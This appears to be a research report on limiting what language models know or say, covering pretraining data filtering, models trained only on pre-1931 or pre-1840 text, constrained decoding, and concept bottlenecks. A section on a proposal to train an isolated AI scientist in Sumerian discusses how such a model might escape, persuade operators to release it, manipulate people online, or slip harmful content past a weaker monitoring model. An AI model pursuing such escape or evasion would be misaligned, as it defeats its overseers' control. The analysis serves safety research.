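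The slowdown grew with model size. Suppose that the loss on medical papers falls as B·C^(−α) for unfiltered models and as A·C^(−β) for filtered ones, where C is the computation spent on training. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (A/B)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α),

where C is now the computation spent on the filtered model. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improved at medicine more slowly as they grew, so β is smaller than α and the slowdown increases with C. A larger model can learn more medicine from ordinary text, but it gains much less from text with most of the medicine taken out.

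### Why this works when a word ban might not

These filters removed the evidence about a subject along with its words. O'Brien and colleagues used their blocklist to find documents, then discarded them whole. If they had deleted only the 6,178 terms, the descriptions of experiments and their results would have stayed in the corpus, and a model could still have learned from them.

Token filtering leaves the rest of the document in place, but it removes more than a list of words would, because whether it removes a word depends on what the passage is about. It can keep "insert" in a sentence about a parking meter and remove it from one about a catheter, which a fixed vocabulary could not do.

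Comparing loss masking with removal suggests that reading words affects what a model learns, even when it never has to predict them. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the largest model trained with removal needed more than four times as much medical text in later training as the largest one trained with loss masking. Under loss masking, learning what a medical term meant could still help a model predict the ordinary words after it.

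Protein models provide a cleaner test, because filtering their training data removes evidence without removing any vocabulary. These models learn from sequences of letters that stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and viral proteins use the same letters as other proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed on others, and the effect grew with model size, as it did for medicine.

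O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite scientific papers on their subject, keeping the vocabulary but making the claims false. They added these papers to the filtered training text, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. Adding the papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the hazard test. They suspect that text full of biological terms made the models better at guessing the answers.

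#### What the filtered models could still recognise

Filtering left some information about medicine in the models. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. With small models, though, probes were worse at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers if the models had trained on token-filtered text.

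Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models were mainly separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. A model could do that without having learned any medicine, just as an English reader who knows no Finnish can tell that a Finnish page isn't in English. This helped when the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more questions about other things.

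### Text that filters miss and text they waste

A filter has to find nearly all the relevant text without discarding too much else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites test results for O'Brien and colleagues' filter. The filter's blocklist caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant.

The blocklist alone discarded 8.4 per cent of documents in the main training corpus. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier and discarded only documents that scored at least 0.5 out of 1, the share fell to 0.94 per cent. If the classifier was right, about eight out of nine documents the blocklist alone discarded were harmless. Losing them barely changed scores on the general tests, but those tests were not designed to show whether a model had become less useful to, say, an immunologist.

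Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77 per cent of all documents contained at least one medical token. Filtering out whole documents therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many short medical passages behind, which helps explain why filtering individual tokens had a much larger effect.

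Token filtering also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately introduced errors, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, but it also lowers performance on other subjects. Filtering that began 40 per cent of the way through training was only about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start.

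Published accounts of new models rarely give figures like these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sexual material and personal data and says that filters for individual harms will come later.

#### Confining a subject to one part of the network

Shilov and colleagues looked for a method that depends less on finding every relevant passage. They reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When a passage was labelled as being about that subject, training changed only the reserved part, and at the end they set its weights to zero. They call this localization. Unlabelled passages could change the whole network, but those about the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved part, apparently because it had already started to specialise in that subject.

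Researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they set the weights reserved for Spanish to zero, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 tokens of it. An ordinary filter that missed the same passages would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

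In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. One filter discarded only the articles labelled as biology, which left some biology in articles on medicine and chemistry. A stricter filter discarded those articles too, so the model learned much less about medicine and chemistry. With localization, the model was better at these two subjects than with the stricter filter, but worse at biology than with either filter. The researchers corrected for the very low probabilities that such a model gives to words from the removed subject, so those probabilities alone do not explain the result.

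Localization made general learning about 6 per cent slower. The largest model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured loss instead of testing what the models could do. The method doesn't restrict the training text, since the model trains on all of it, including the passages on the subject to be removed. It is an alternative to a restricted language for a developer who can identify only some of the relevant text.

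### Learning the subject later

Filtering controls only what a model learns in pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, later needed only about 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Pretraining had used about 20 billion tokens.

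This is far less than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two studies measured different things. Answering specialist questions requires particular facts, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how people write them. A developer who wants to know how long a model will stay ignorant therefore has to specify which knowledge it must lack.

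Glarou and Jaggi also slowed relearning by adjusting the model at regular intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, roughly 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its general abilities hardly changed. The viral protein models could also relearn most of what filtering had kept from them with modest resources, though larger models needed more. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cautions that text on other subjects can still support the removed skill, and that slow relearning may have causes other than missing information.

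#### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A model may not need further training to use knowledge that was filtered out of its training text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions about their removed subject, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had just read the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary.

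The filtered models could evidently understand a passage about the subject after training on almost no text about it. They had learned English, general science and how to find an answer in a passage, and could put the new information in those terms. Filtering had removed facts more than the ability to take them in, which is a much smaller restriction than the one Orwell's Party wanted.

How much this matters depends on where the facts come from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the information for a model, a person could use the search engine directly, so the model adds little danger. A company that controls access to its model could even benefit from in-context learning. It could train the model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only for users it trusts.

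### Scraps and scattered hints

A model may still learn something from the text a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a model from 2019, trained on English web pages that occasionally included a little French, such as an English speaker quoting a French sentence. Someone sorting those pages by language would have classed them as English, but GPT-2 still learned enough from them to show a basic ability in French when given the right prompts.

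A fact is harder to filter out when no passage states it, even in part of a sentence. Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can sometimes combine hints from many separate training examples. Their model worked out from a list of distances that "City 50337" was Paris. A filter that checks one document at a time would find only the distance between two places in each.

Researchers have since found that models generalize more broadly from such examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained to always choose the riskier of two options and could then describe themselves as inclined to take risks. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave in other ways as if it were living in that century.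 *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples.

These models, like the one that identified Paris, had first been trained on a large, ordinary corpus, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model could piece together a subject missing from its pretraining.

The filtering experiments are better evidence on whether a model can learn a removed subject from leftover scraps and hints, because their filters must have missed many of them. Rathi and Radford's models still scored little better than chance on medical exams. However, their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they suggest that much more capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that slip through. Siddiqui and colleagues add that matching a capability to the data responsible for it is an open research problem,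 so a developer can't simply list the hints and remove them.

### Why deception is harder to remove than virology

Virology has a large technical vocabulary, and most of the detailed knowledge is in documents written for specialists, whereas deception appears throughout ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term on their blocklist only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in a collection of biology papers were in papers on the target subjects. Few words would pass a similar test for deception. "Lie" also means to recline, and a sentence like "He said he had been working late, and put the theatre ticket in the fire" can show a husband deceiving his wife without any special vocabulary.

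To remove deception from the training text, a developer would have to find and remove every passage that involves it, including detective stories, poker guides, fraud warnings, descriptions of camouflage, plans for surprise parties, and much of history and politics. A model trained on the remaining text would be poorly prepared to warn someone about a scam. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the subject, says that filtering can reduce a model's exposure to deceptive patterns but often costs too much at scale. It adds that models may learn to deceive because later training rewards the wrong behaviour, which no filter on the pretraining text would prevent.

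O'Brien and colleagues describe studies in which researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of the pretraining data, then trained the models to behave safely. In some tests, it was easier to get harmful answers from these models than from models trained on the unfiltered text. Models trained with fewer toxic examples can also be worse at recognising toxic text.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. A model doesn't need hard-to-find knowledge to be rude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours.

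Deceiving someone takes little specialised knowledge. A deceiver needs to understand that other people can have false beliefs and that what they hear affects what they believe. A model could learn the first from stories about honest mistakes, such as Romeo's belief that Juliet is dead, and the second from almost any conversation. Even if a developer removed every lie from the corpus, a capable model might combine these ideas and work out that saying something false can give someone a false belief. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove the honest mistakes too.

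## Models trained only on texts from the past

Training a model only on old texts excludes later subjects without requiring a developer to decide what belongs to them. English text from before 1931 contains no words for programming languages, nuclear power stations or the Second World War, and no evidence of them, because its writers knew nothing about them. Several groups have trained models from scratch on such text, mostly to study history, language or forecasting.

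Telling a modern model to behave as if its training had stopped earlier is a poor substitute for training it only on older texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper about using historical models to study the human mind, notes that the instruction does not reliably remove what the model learned about later years. A model told to answer as if it were 1913 might still advise against buying shares in a German shipping company because of the war that followed.

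### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They chose the date because works that old are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern web pages.

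The twin did better than talkie on standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. They suspect that the rest comes from poor scans and a different mix of subjects. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, so missing more than ninety years of new vocabulary seems to have done little harm to talkie's general ability with English and numbers.

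### Learning to program from a few examples

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on no text about digital computers could learn to write programs in Python. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and put a few randomly chosen Python functions into the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. They repeated the test with pairs of old-text and modern models of different sizes.

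The models trained on old text improved slowly and steadily with size but did far worse than their twins. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. If *x* is a letter's position, counting from 0 to 25, the two functions are

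encode: (x + 5) mod 26

decode: (x − 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means going back to the start after the last letter. The model copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign, which was correct.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but it is weak evidence by itself. The copied line contains three plus or minus signs, because the program also has to convert letters into numbers and back. A model that flipped one of them at random would be right a third of the time, and this model had 100 attempts. Even if it did understand inverse functions, books from before 1931 explain ciphers and describe subtraction as the reverse of addition, so the model only had to connect a concept it already had with an unfamiliar notation. None of its successes required a concept specific to programming, such as a variable whose value changes while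 the program runs.

In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (Sloan, 2026), Robin Sloan points out that a smart person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, and concludes that talkie can't really do so. But that person could study for months, run programs and see what went wrong, while talkie had only the examples in its prompt. The comparison with the twin is also uneven, because the web pages the twin was trained on included computer code. A better test of concept formation would be to take talkie and a modern model that had never seen code, train both on the same programs, and compare how many examples each needed.

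### Testing a model in its own language

A model trained on old text may also fail a test because the wording is unfamiliar. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They tested it on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a description, usually of an everyday activity.

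The researchers removed items that required modern knowledge, leaving subjects such as cooking and fishing. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite many of the remaining items in an older style, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would average 25 percent.

| Model | Original items | Modern subjects removed | Rewritten in older style |
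|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| The 1913 model | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie (text up to 1930) | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

Removing modern subjects made little difference, but changing the style lowered the modern models' scores and raised those of the two oldest models. Since the scores moved in opposite directions, the rewriting can't simply have made the questions easier or harder for every model. A developer who tested a restricted model in ordinary English could therefore mistake trouble with the wording for a missing concept.

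Luo and colleagues also restricted the vocabulary when they taught the model to follow instructions. Every response in the training examples could contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913 and a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". A program discarded any response that broke this rule.

A modern model compared the 1913 model's answers with those of GPT-1900, which had learned from responses that a modern model wrote freely, and chose the 1913 model's answers 46.5 per cent of the time. The vocabulary rule did not stop the 1913 model from learning to answer questions, but it may have made the answers worse, since they were chosen less than half the time even though the model has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900.

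### Where a model's knowledge stops

To check that the 1913 model was ignorant of later events, Luo and colleagues measured its loss on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They divided the loss by the length of the text:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

The loss is the total over the whole description, in natural logarithms. The average loss rose around 1913, while a modern model's stayed roughly flat. Levine and colleagues had found a similar rise for talkie using nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s.

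Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, ran a more controlled test with classical Chinese. The main model has 983 million parameters and learned from 12,262 books that Liu had selected as written before 1840. The test text was a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927, which describes events year by year and was not in the training data. Liu compared the model's loss per character, *L*, with that of a modern model, *M*:

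ratio = (L / M for events after 1840) / (L / M for events up to 1820).

Dividing by the modern model's loss corrects for some passages being harder to predict than others. The ratio was 1.38 for the historical model and about 1.00 when Liu replaced it with other modern models.

Liu then trained two smaller models that differed only in their training text. One used the books from before 1840, and the other used the same books plus court records and other works from later years, which made the corpus 2.7 per cent longer. The additions lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' losses were within 2 per cent of each other in every decade before the 1820s, but from the 1820s on, the model without the additions did worse. As in the experiments that filtered out a subject, leaving out evidence about a period hurt predictions about that period and hardly affected others.

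The models were trained on books written up to 1840, but their knowledge began to run out closer to 1820. The court's official record of the reign that began in 1821 was not compiled until 1856, so leaving out books written after 1840 also removed much of the evidence about the previous twenty years. A developer who selects text by its date of writing may unintentionally remove information about the years before the cutoff.

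Another of Liu's tests shows how much a model can guess from language alone. Educated Chinese men traditionally had a courtesy name as well as a given name. When the main model had to choose a person's courtesy name from four options, it was right 82 per cent of the time for people who died before 1800 and 35 per cent for people born in 1840 or later. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, but the two names are often related in meaning, so a model can do somewhat better without any information about the person.

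### A lung and a carriage of fire

A model's response to a word newer than its training texts might show whether it can form the concept from ideas it already has. For *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, most of them British. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss; lower is better) on unseen Victorian prose was 37.6, compared with 68.8 for GPT-2 and 16.5 for Mistral-7B, a larger modern model. Two literature scholars tried to distinguish ten of the model's passages from ten real Victorian ones. One identified all the model's passages, and the other mistook four of them for real ones.

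When the researchers prompted the model with the word "computer", it wrote about an enlarged right lung full of pus. Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret this as a kind of explanation by analogy. They argue that Victorians associated computing with actuarial tables, and those tables with statistics of death and disease, including lung disease.

A simpler explanation is that the model continued an unfamiliar prompt with a common type of text. More than 10,000 of its training documents were medical, and the output reads like a doctor's case notes. Nothing in it is about calculation, although "computer" already meant a person who did calculations. The response to "internet" was about the sea being its great enemy. To show that the model was drawing an analogy, the researchers would need to prompt it with many unfamiliar words and find that lungs came up more often after "computer" than after the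 others.

One of Liu's examples is more convincing. In the mid-nineteenth century, one Chinese word for a train was a compound meaning "fire-wheel carriage". Asked to continue a sentence that began with this word, the 1840 model wrote that it was so named because it had the force of fire. The parts of the compound gave the model a clue, as the parts of a Toki Pona compound do for its speakers. But this was one of two examples that Liu chose from 14 prompts, and the answer would also fit a burning cart.

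### Modern text that slips in

Results like these are hard to interpret if the training text contains anything modern. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. It had also learned some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove documents with phrases from after 1930, but it missed some. They explain that modern text can get in through misdated documents or introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books.

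Luo and colleagues found that their own model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they traced both leaks to a library catalogue. The catalogue sometimes dated volumes of a journal or other series by the year the series began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 passed the filter.

Liu's first corpus had more serious errors. Many of the Chinese books had no date, so Liu assigned each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. The corpus contained hardly anything from between 1644 and 1840 but included twentieth-century text. When Liu gave the model trained on it a list of emperors' reign names up to 1840, its top prediction for the next character was the first character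 of the following reign name, used from 1851. In the model trained on the corrected corpus, that character ranked 203rd.

After the correction, most of the modern names and phrases that Liu had searched for were gone. A search for other signs of modern text still found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic, as well as four books that may have been written after 1840. None of Liu's tests on the model detected this material.

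Testing a model's memory of events can miss leaks too. Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 events and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some further information. Talkie was right about 34.5 per cent of events from before its cutoff and almost none from after it. The 1913 model was right about 6.2 per cent of events from before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent from after it. Since the models recalled so few of the earlier events, their failure to recall later ones is only weak evidence that the corpus contained no text from after the cutoff.

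Developers can also introduce modern ideas after pretraining. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse partly by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers. After this training, a smaller version of talkie answered in the style of internet listicles.

### Bad scans

Modern text that leaks into a historical model's training data can make the model look better at reaching modern ideas than it is. Poor scans can have the opposite effect. Texts from 1930 were published in print, so computers have to convert images of the pages into text. In one conversion of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" came out as "^e^merald ^reen".

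Levine and colleagues compared models trained on conventional scans with models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. For a given amount of computation, models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from the scans as from the transcriptions, but simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI systems read the pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts, so using them to correct the scans can make leakage worse.

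Scanning errors probably explain part of the gap between talkie and its twin, which was trained on web pages that were never scanned. Training another twin on modern text with similar errors added would help separate the effect of scanning errors from that of missing concepts.

### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, covers the proposal and several related experiments. There seems to be no published result for a model with a 1911 cutoff. *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, comes fairly close, since its training text ends just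 before Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity and light.

In the best-known attempt, Machina Mirabilis, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. Hla described physical observations to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift who can't tell whether the force they feel comes from gravity or from the lift accelerating. The model mostly failed and tended to imitate the language of old physics books. But it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta.

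That answer is less impressive than it sounds, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, and books from before 1900 discuss his theory. The model failed with the lift even though Hla had already supplied one of the most difficult steps, the thought experiment that was an important source of general relativity.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models cannot take the kind of step that led Einstein to general relativity. Einstein had too few observations to find the theory by looking for patterns in data. He couldn't deduce its basic assumptions either, because they were the starting point for his deductions. He needed abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis to explain what he knew. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model could plausibly do the deductions if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but that forming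 those assumptions would require something like a simulation of the physical world.

Machina Mirabilis is a weak test of this argument because it still failed after receiving the thought experiment. Some evidence from mathematics counts against a broad version of Zahavy's claim. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

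The systems that produce new mathematics are much more capable than any historical model. Hla's GPT-1900 was right about only 5.6 per cent of past events in Luo and colleagues' test, so it may not have learned enough nineteenth-century physics to build on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A larger model would be a better candidate for Hassabis's test, but Luo and colleagues warn that later text may be harder to keep out of the training data at that scale, and a few pages from a later physics book could invalidate the result.

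Pretraining on text from before 1911 would do little to make even a very capable model develop general relativity. Nobody knew the theory then, so it could help the model predict only a few things in the text, such as measurements of a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit. The model would have to work the theory out later, when someone asked it to explain those measurements. If a developer instead deleted only "relativity" and related terms from modern text, the theory would still help a model predict the corrections that engineers make to satellite clocks.

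## Restricting a model's outputs or internal codes instead of its training text

Developers can also restrict what a model writes, who can understand that writing, or which of the model's internal signals reach the output, without changing the content of the training text.

### Blocking tokens as the model writes

Constrained decoding limits the tokens a model can write. Developers commonly use it to make a model's output follow a strict format, such as the grammar of a programming language. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token as usual. A separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a complete text in the approved grammar. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

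q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w) if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token *v* given the text so far, *A* is the set of permitted tokens, and the sum covers every token *w* in *A*.

In the textbook example from the start of this report, a model continues "So long and thanks for" with one of four tokens. If a developer bans "all", the program divides each of the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.56.

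| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The model computes its activations before the program changes any probabilities, so at this step they are the same with or without the ban, and a probe would find the same concepts in them. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes the method as working on an unmodified model and acting only when a token is chosen. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the guarantee concerns "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". The model's later activations differ only if the program has chosen a different token for it to read.

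How much a grammar limits expression depends on how many choices it leaves the model, which *Decode-Time Grammars* measures in bits per token. The model has zero bits where the grammar permits only one token, and log₂ *V* bits where it permits all *V* tokens in the vocabulary, or about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. A model that can answer only "yes" or "no" has one bit, so no single answer could explain how to culture a pathogen. Banning 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens removes only 0.03 bits, and the model could express the banned words' meanings in other words, as writers of Basic English do.

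A grammar can also limit which commands a model can use when it operates a computer. But the grammar does not check what a valid program will do, so the model could still cause harm with permitted commands.

#### When a ban changes the answer

Banning a word can also make a model's answers less truthful. Suppose someone asks a model whether the water in a well is safe. The model starts with "It's" 60 per cent of the time and "Don't" 40 per cent. After "It's", it writes "poisoned" 90 per cent of the time and "fine" 10 per cent. After "Don't", it always writes "drink it". The table shows what happens if a developer bans "poisoned".

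| Answer | No ban | Ban applied token by token | Ban applied to whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's poisoned | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| It's fine | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| Don't drink it | 40% | 40% | 87% |

Constrained decoding restricts one token at a time. It lets the model start with "It's" because a permitted answer begins that way, and then "fine" is the only word allowed next. The last column removes the banned answer and rescales the others, which keeps the model's preference for a warning. *GrammarRL* (2026) explains that doing this exactly is generally impractical because it requires the total probability of all permitted continuations. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows a similar distortion in a model that initially gives 17 permitted texts the same probability. Banning all other texts should leave each of the 17 with a probability of 1/17, but blocking tokens one by one makes their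 probabilities unequal.

Developers can also ask a model to avoid a subject. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to avoid a concept almost stopped mentioning it, but researchers could still recover it from the models' internal activity. The models' text was also closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text from prompts that didn't mention it. An instruction to avoid a concept has to mention it, and that mention may make the model represent it. Banning tokens without telling the model might therefore have less of this effect.

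### A scientist that writes only Sumerian

A 2024 proposal is to cut a model off from people by training it in a language that hardly anyone can read. The model would be an AI scientist in a narrow field such as designing medicines. Developers would translate a large scientific corpus into Sumerian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia, train the scientist only on the translation, and keep it in a secure environment. A less capable model, the reporter, would translate the scientist's writing into English only if it was about medical research. People could communicate with the scientist only through the reporter.

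Sumerian died out about 4,000 years ago and has no known relatives, and the authors guess that fewer than 1,000 experts understand it fluently. The scientist could not persuade its operators to release it without first getting its message past the reporter. If the scientist escaped, it would find it harder to manipulate people online, and any Sumerian on the internet outside the study of ancient texts would look suspicious.

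The plan would not deprive the scientist of concepts. A corpus with no way to refer to enzymes or clinical trials would be useless for designing medicines, so the translators would have to coin the missing terms. One commenter was almost sure that Sumerian had words for "artificial" and "intelligence" but doubted that it had one for "paracetamol", and another suggested asking experts in Sumerian to invent the words. The scientist would then learn from much the same evidence under different names. The Othello network was in a similar position when researchers scrambled the names of the squares, and it still built the same map of the board.

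The Sumerian proposal rests on the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the abilities its job needs. A system that designs medicines, for example, doesn't need to chat with strangers. The authors argue that society can withstand some abilities better than others, and that developers can train systems without the ones it is most vulnerable to. They offer Sumerian as an illustration of one layer of safety among several and don't vouch for the exact plan. They say they spent only about two hours researching the language.

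#### Objections

The translation would be an enormous job. About five million words of Sumerian text survive, according to the magazine Prospect, and the web corpus C4 is more than 20,000 times as long. The authors mention a small project that trained a model to translate Sumerian into English reasonably well. They take this as evidence that translating English into Sumerian is feasible too, though the results would probably not be fluent. One commenter suggested that an obscure language might double the cost of training and recommended Welsh as a cheaper way to get most of the benefit. The reply was that Welsh speakers have online communities that an escaped model could contact. A company that paid the extra cost would also have to compete with companies that didn't.

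Translation could also lose precision. If the translators called paracetamol "pain powder", the scientist might confuse it with aspirin. The translators could avoid this by coining a separate term for every drug and procedure, but then they would have to use thousands of new terms consistently across the corpus. Some material, such as equations and chemical formulas, would not need translating, so the scientist would share at least that with its operators.

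A more serious objection is that overseers could no longer read the scientist's reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can check these for errors or signs of bad intentions. One commenter thought that if models do most of their reasoning this way, developers should just use English. A more capable reporter could answer questions about the scientist's reasoning, but people would then have to trust the reporter.

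How much overseers would lose depends on how well the written steps reflect what the model is doing. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, asked the model Qwen2.5 for predictions with step-by-step explanations. They measured how much of the information behind the next token was missing from the explanation, on a scale where 0 means none was missing. The scores were consistently above 0.8. Reading a model's English reasoning is therefore not a reliable way to find out what drives its answers, but overseers can still catch some problems that the model writes down.

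The proposal also does little about dangers that don't depend on human language. A model could become very good at physics or at breaking into computers without being able to talk to anyone. Even its medical reports could contain instructions with harmful side effects that the reporter was not capable enough to notice. The isolation also might not last, since a capable model with any contact with the outside world might eventually learn another language.

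### Forcing predictions through named concepts

Constrained decoding and the Sumerian plan both leave a model free to use any concept internally. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, which are meant to base their predictions only on concepts that people have named. The first part of the network turns an input *x* into a list of scores *c*, one for each concept, and the second part predicts the answer *y* from those scores alone:

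x → c → y.

For example, a model might diagnose Parkinson's disease from motion sensor data by first scoring "increased tremors" and a few other symptoms. Training uses one loss for errors in the scores and another for errors in the diagnosis, so someone has to label the training examples with the right symptoms. In the original design, the part of the model that makes the diagnosis takes a weighted sum of the scores, so a doctor can see how much each symptom contributed.

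The scores would then be a restricted language inside the network. If nobody had named a concept, the second part of the network could not receive it.

#### How extra information gets through

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with a network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so both concepts were always false. Someone who knew only that would be right half the time, but the network was right 69 per cent of the time. This happened even though the researchers had finished training the part that predicts the concepts before they trained the part that predicts odd or even.

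The network could do this because its scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, which also reflected how much each image looked like a 4 or a 5. An invented example shows how this works:

| Digit in the image | Odd or even | Score for "is a 4" | Rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Odd | 0.20 | No |
| 7 | Odd | 0.15 | No |
| 0 | Even | 0.02 | No |
| 2 | Even | 0.01 | No |

The rounded answers are all the same, but a network that calls every digit with a score above 0.1 odd will always be right. Researchers call this extra information leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

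I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where *ĉ* stands for the scores, *c* now stands for the yes-or-no concepts, and *y* is the answer. This has the same form as the earlier formula for how much a hidden variable helps with prediction. In the example, the rounded answers leave one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd, and the scores leave none, so the leakage is one bit.

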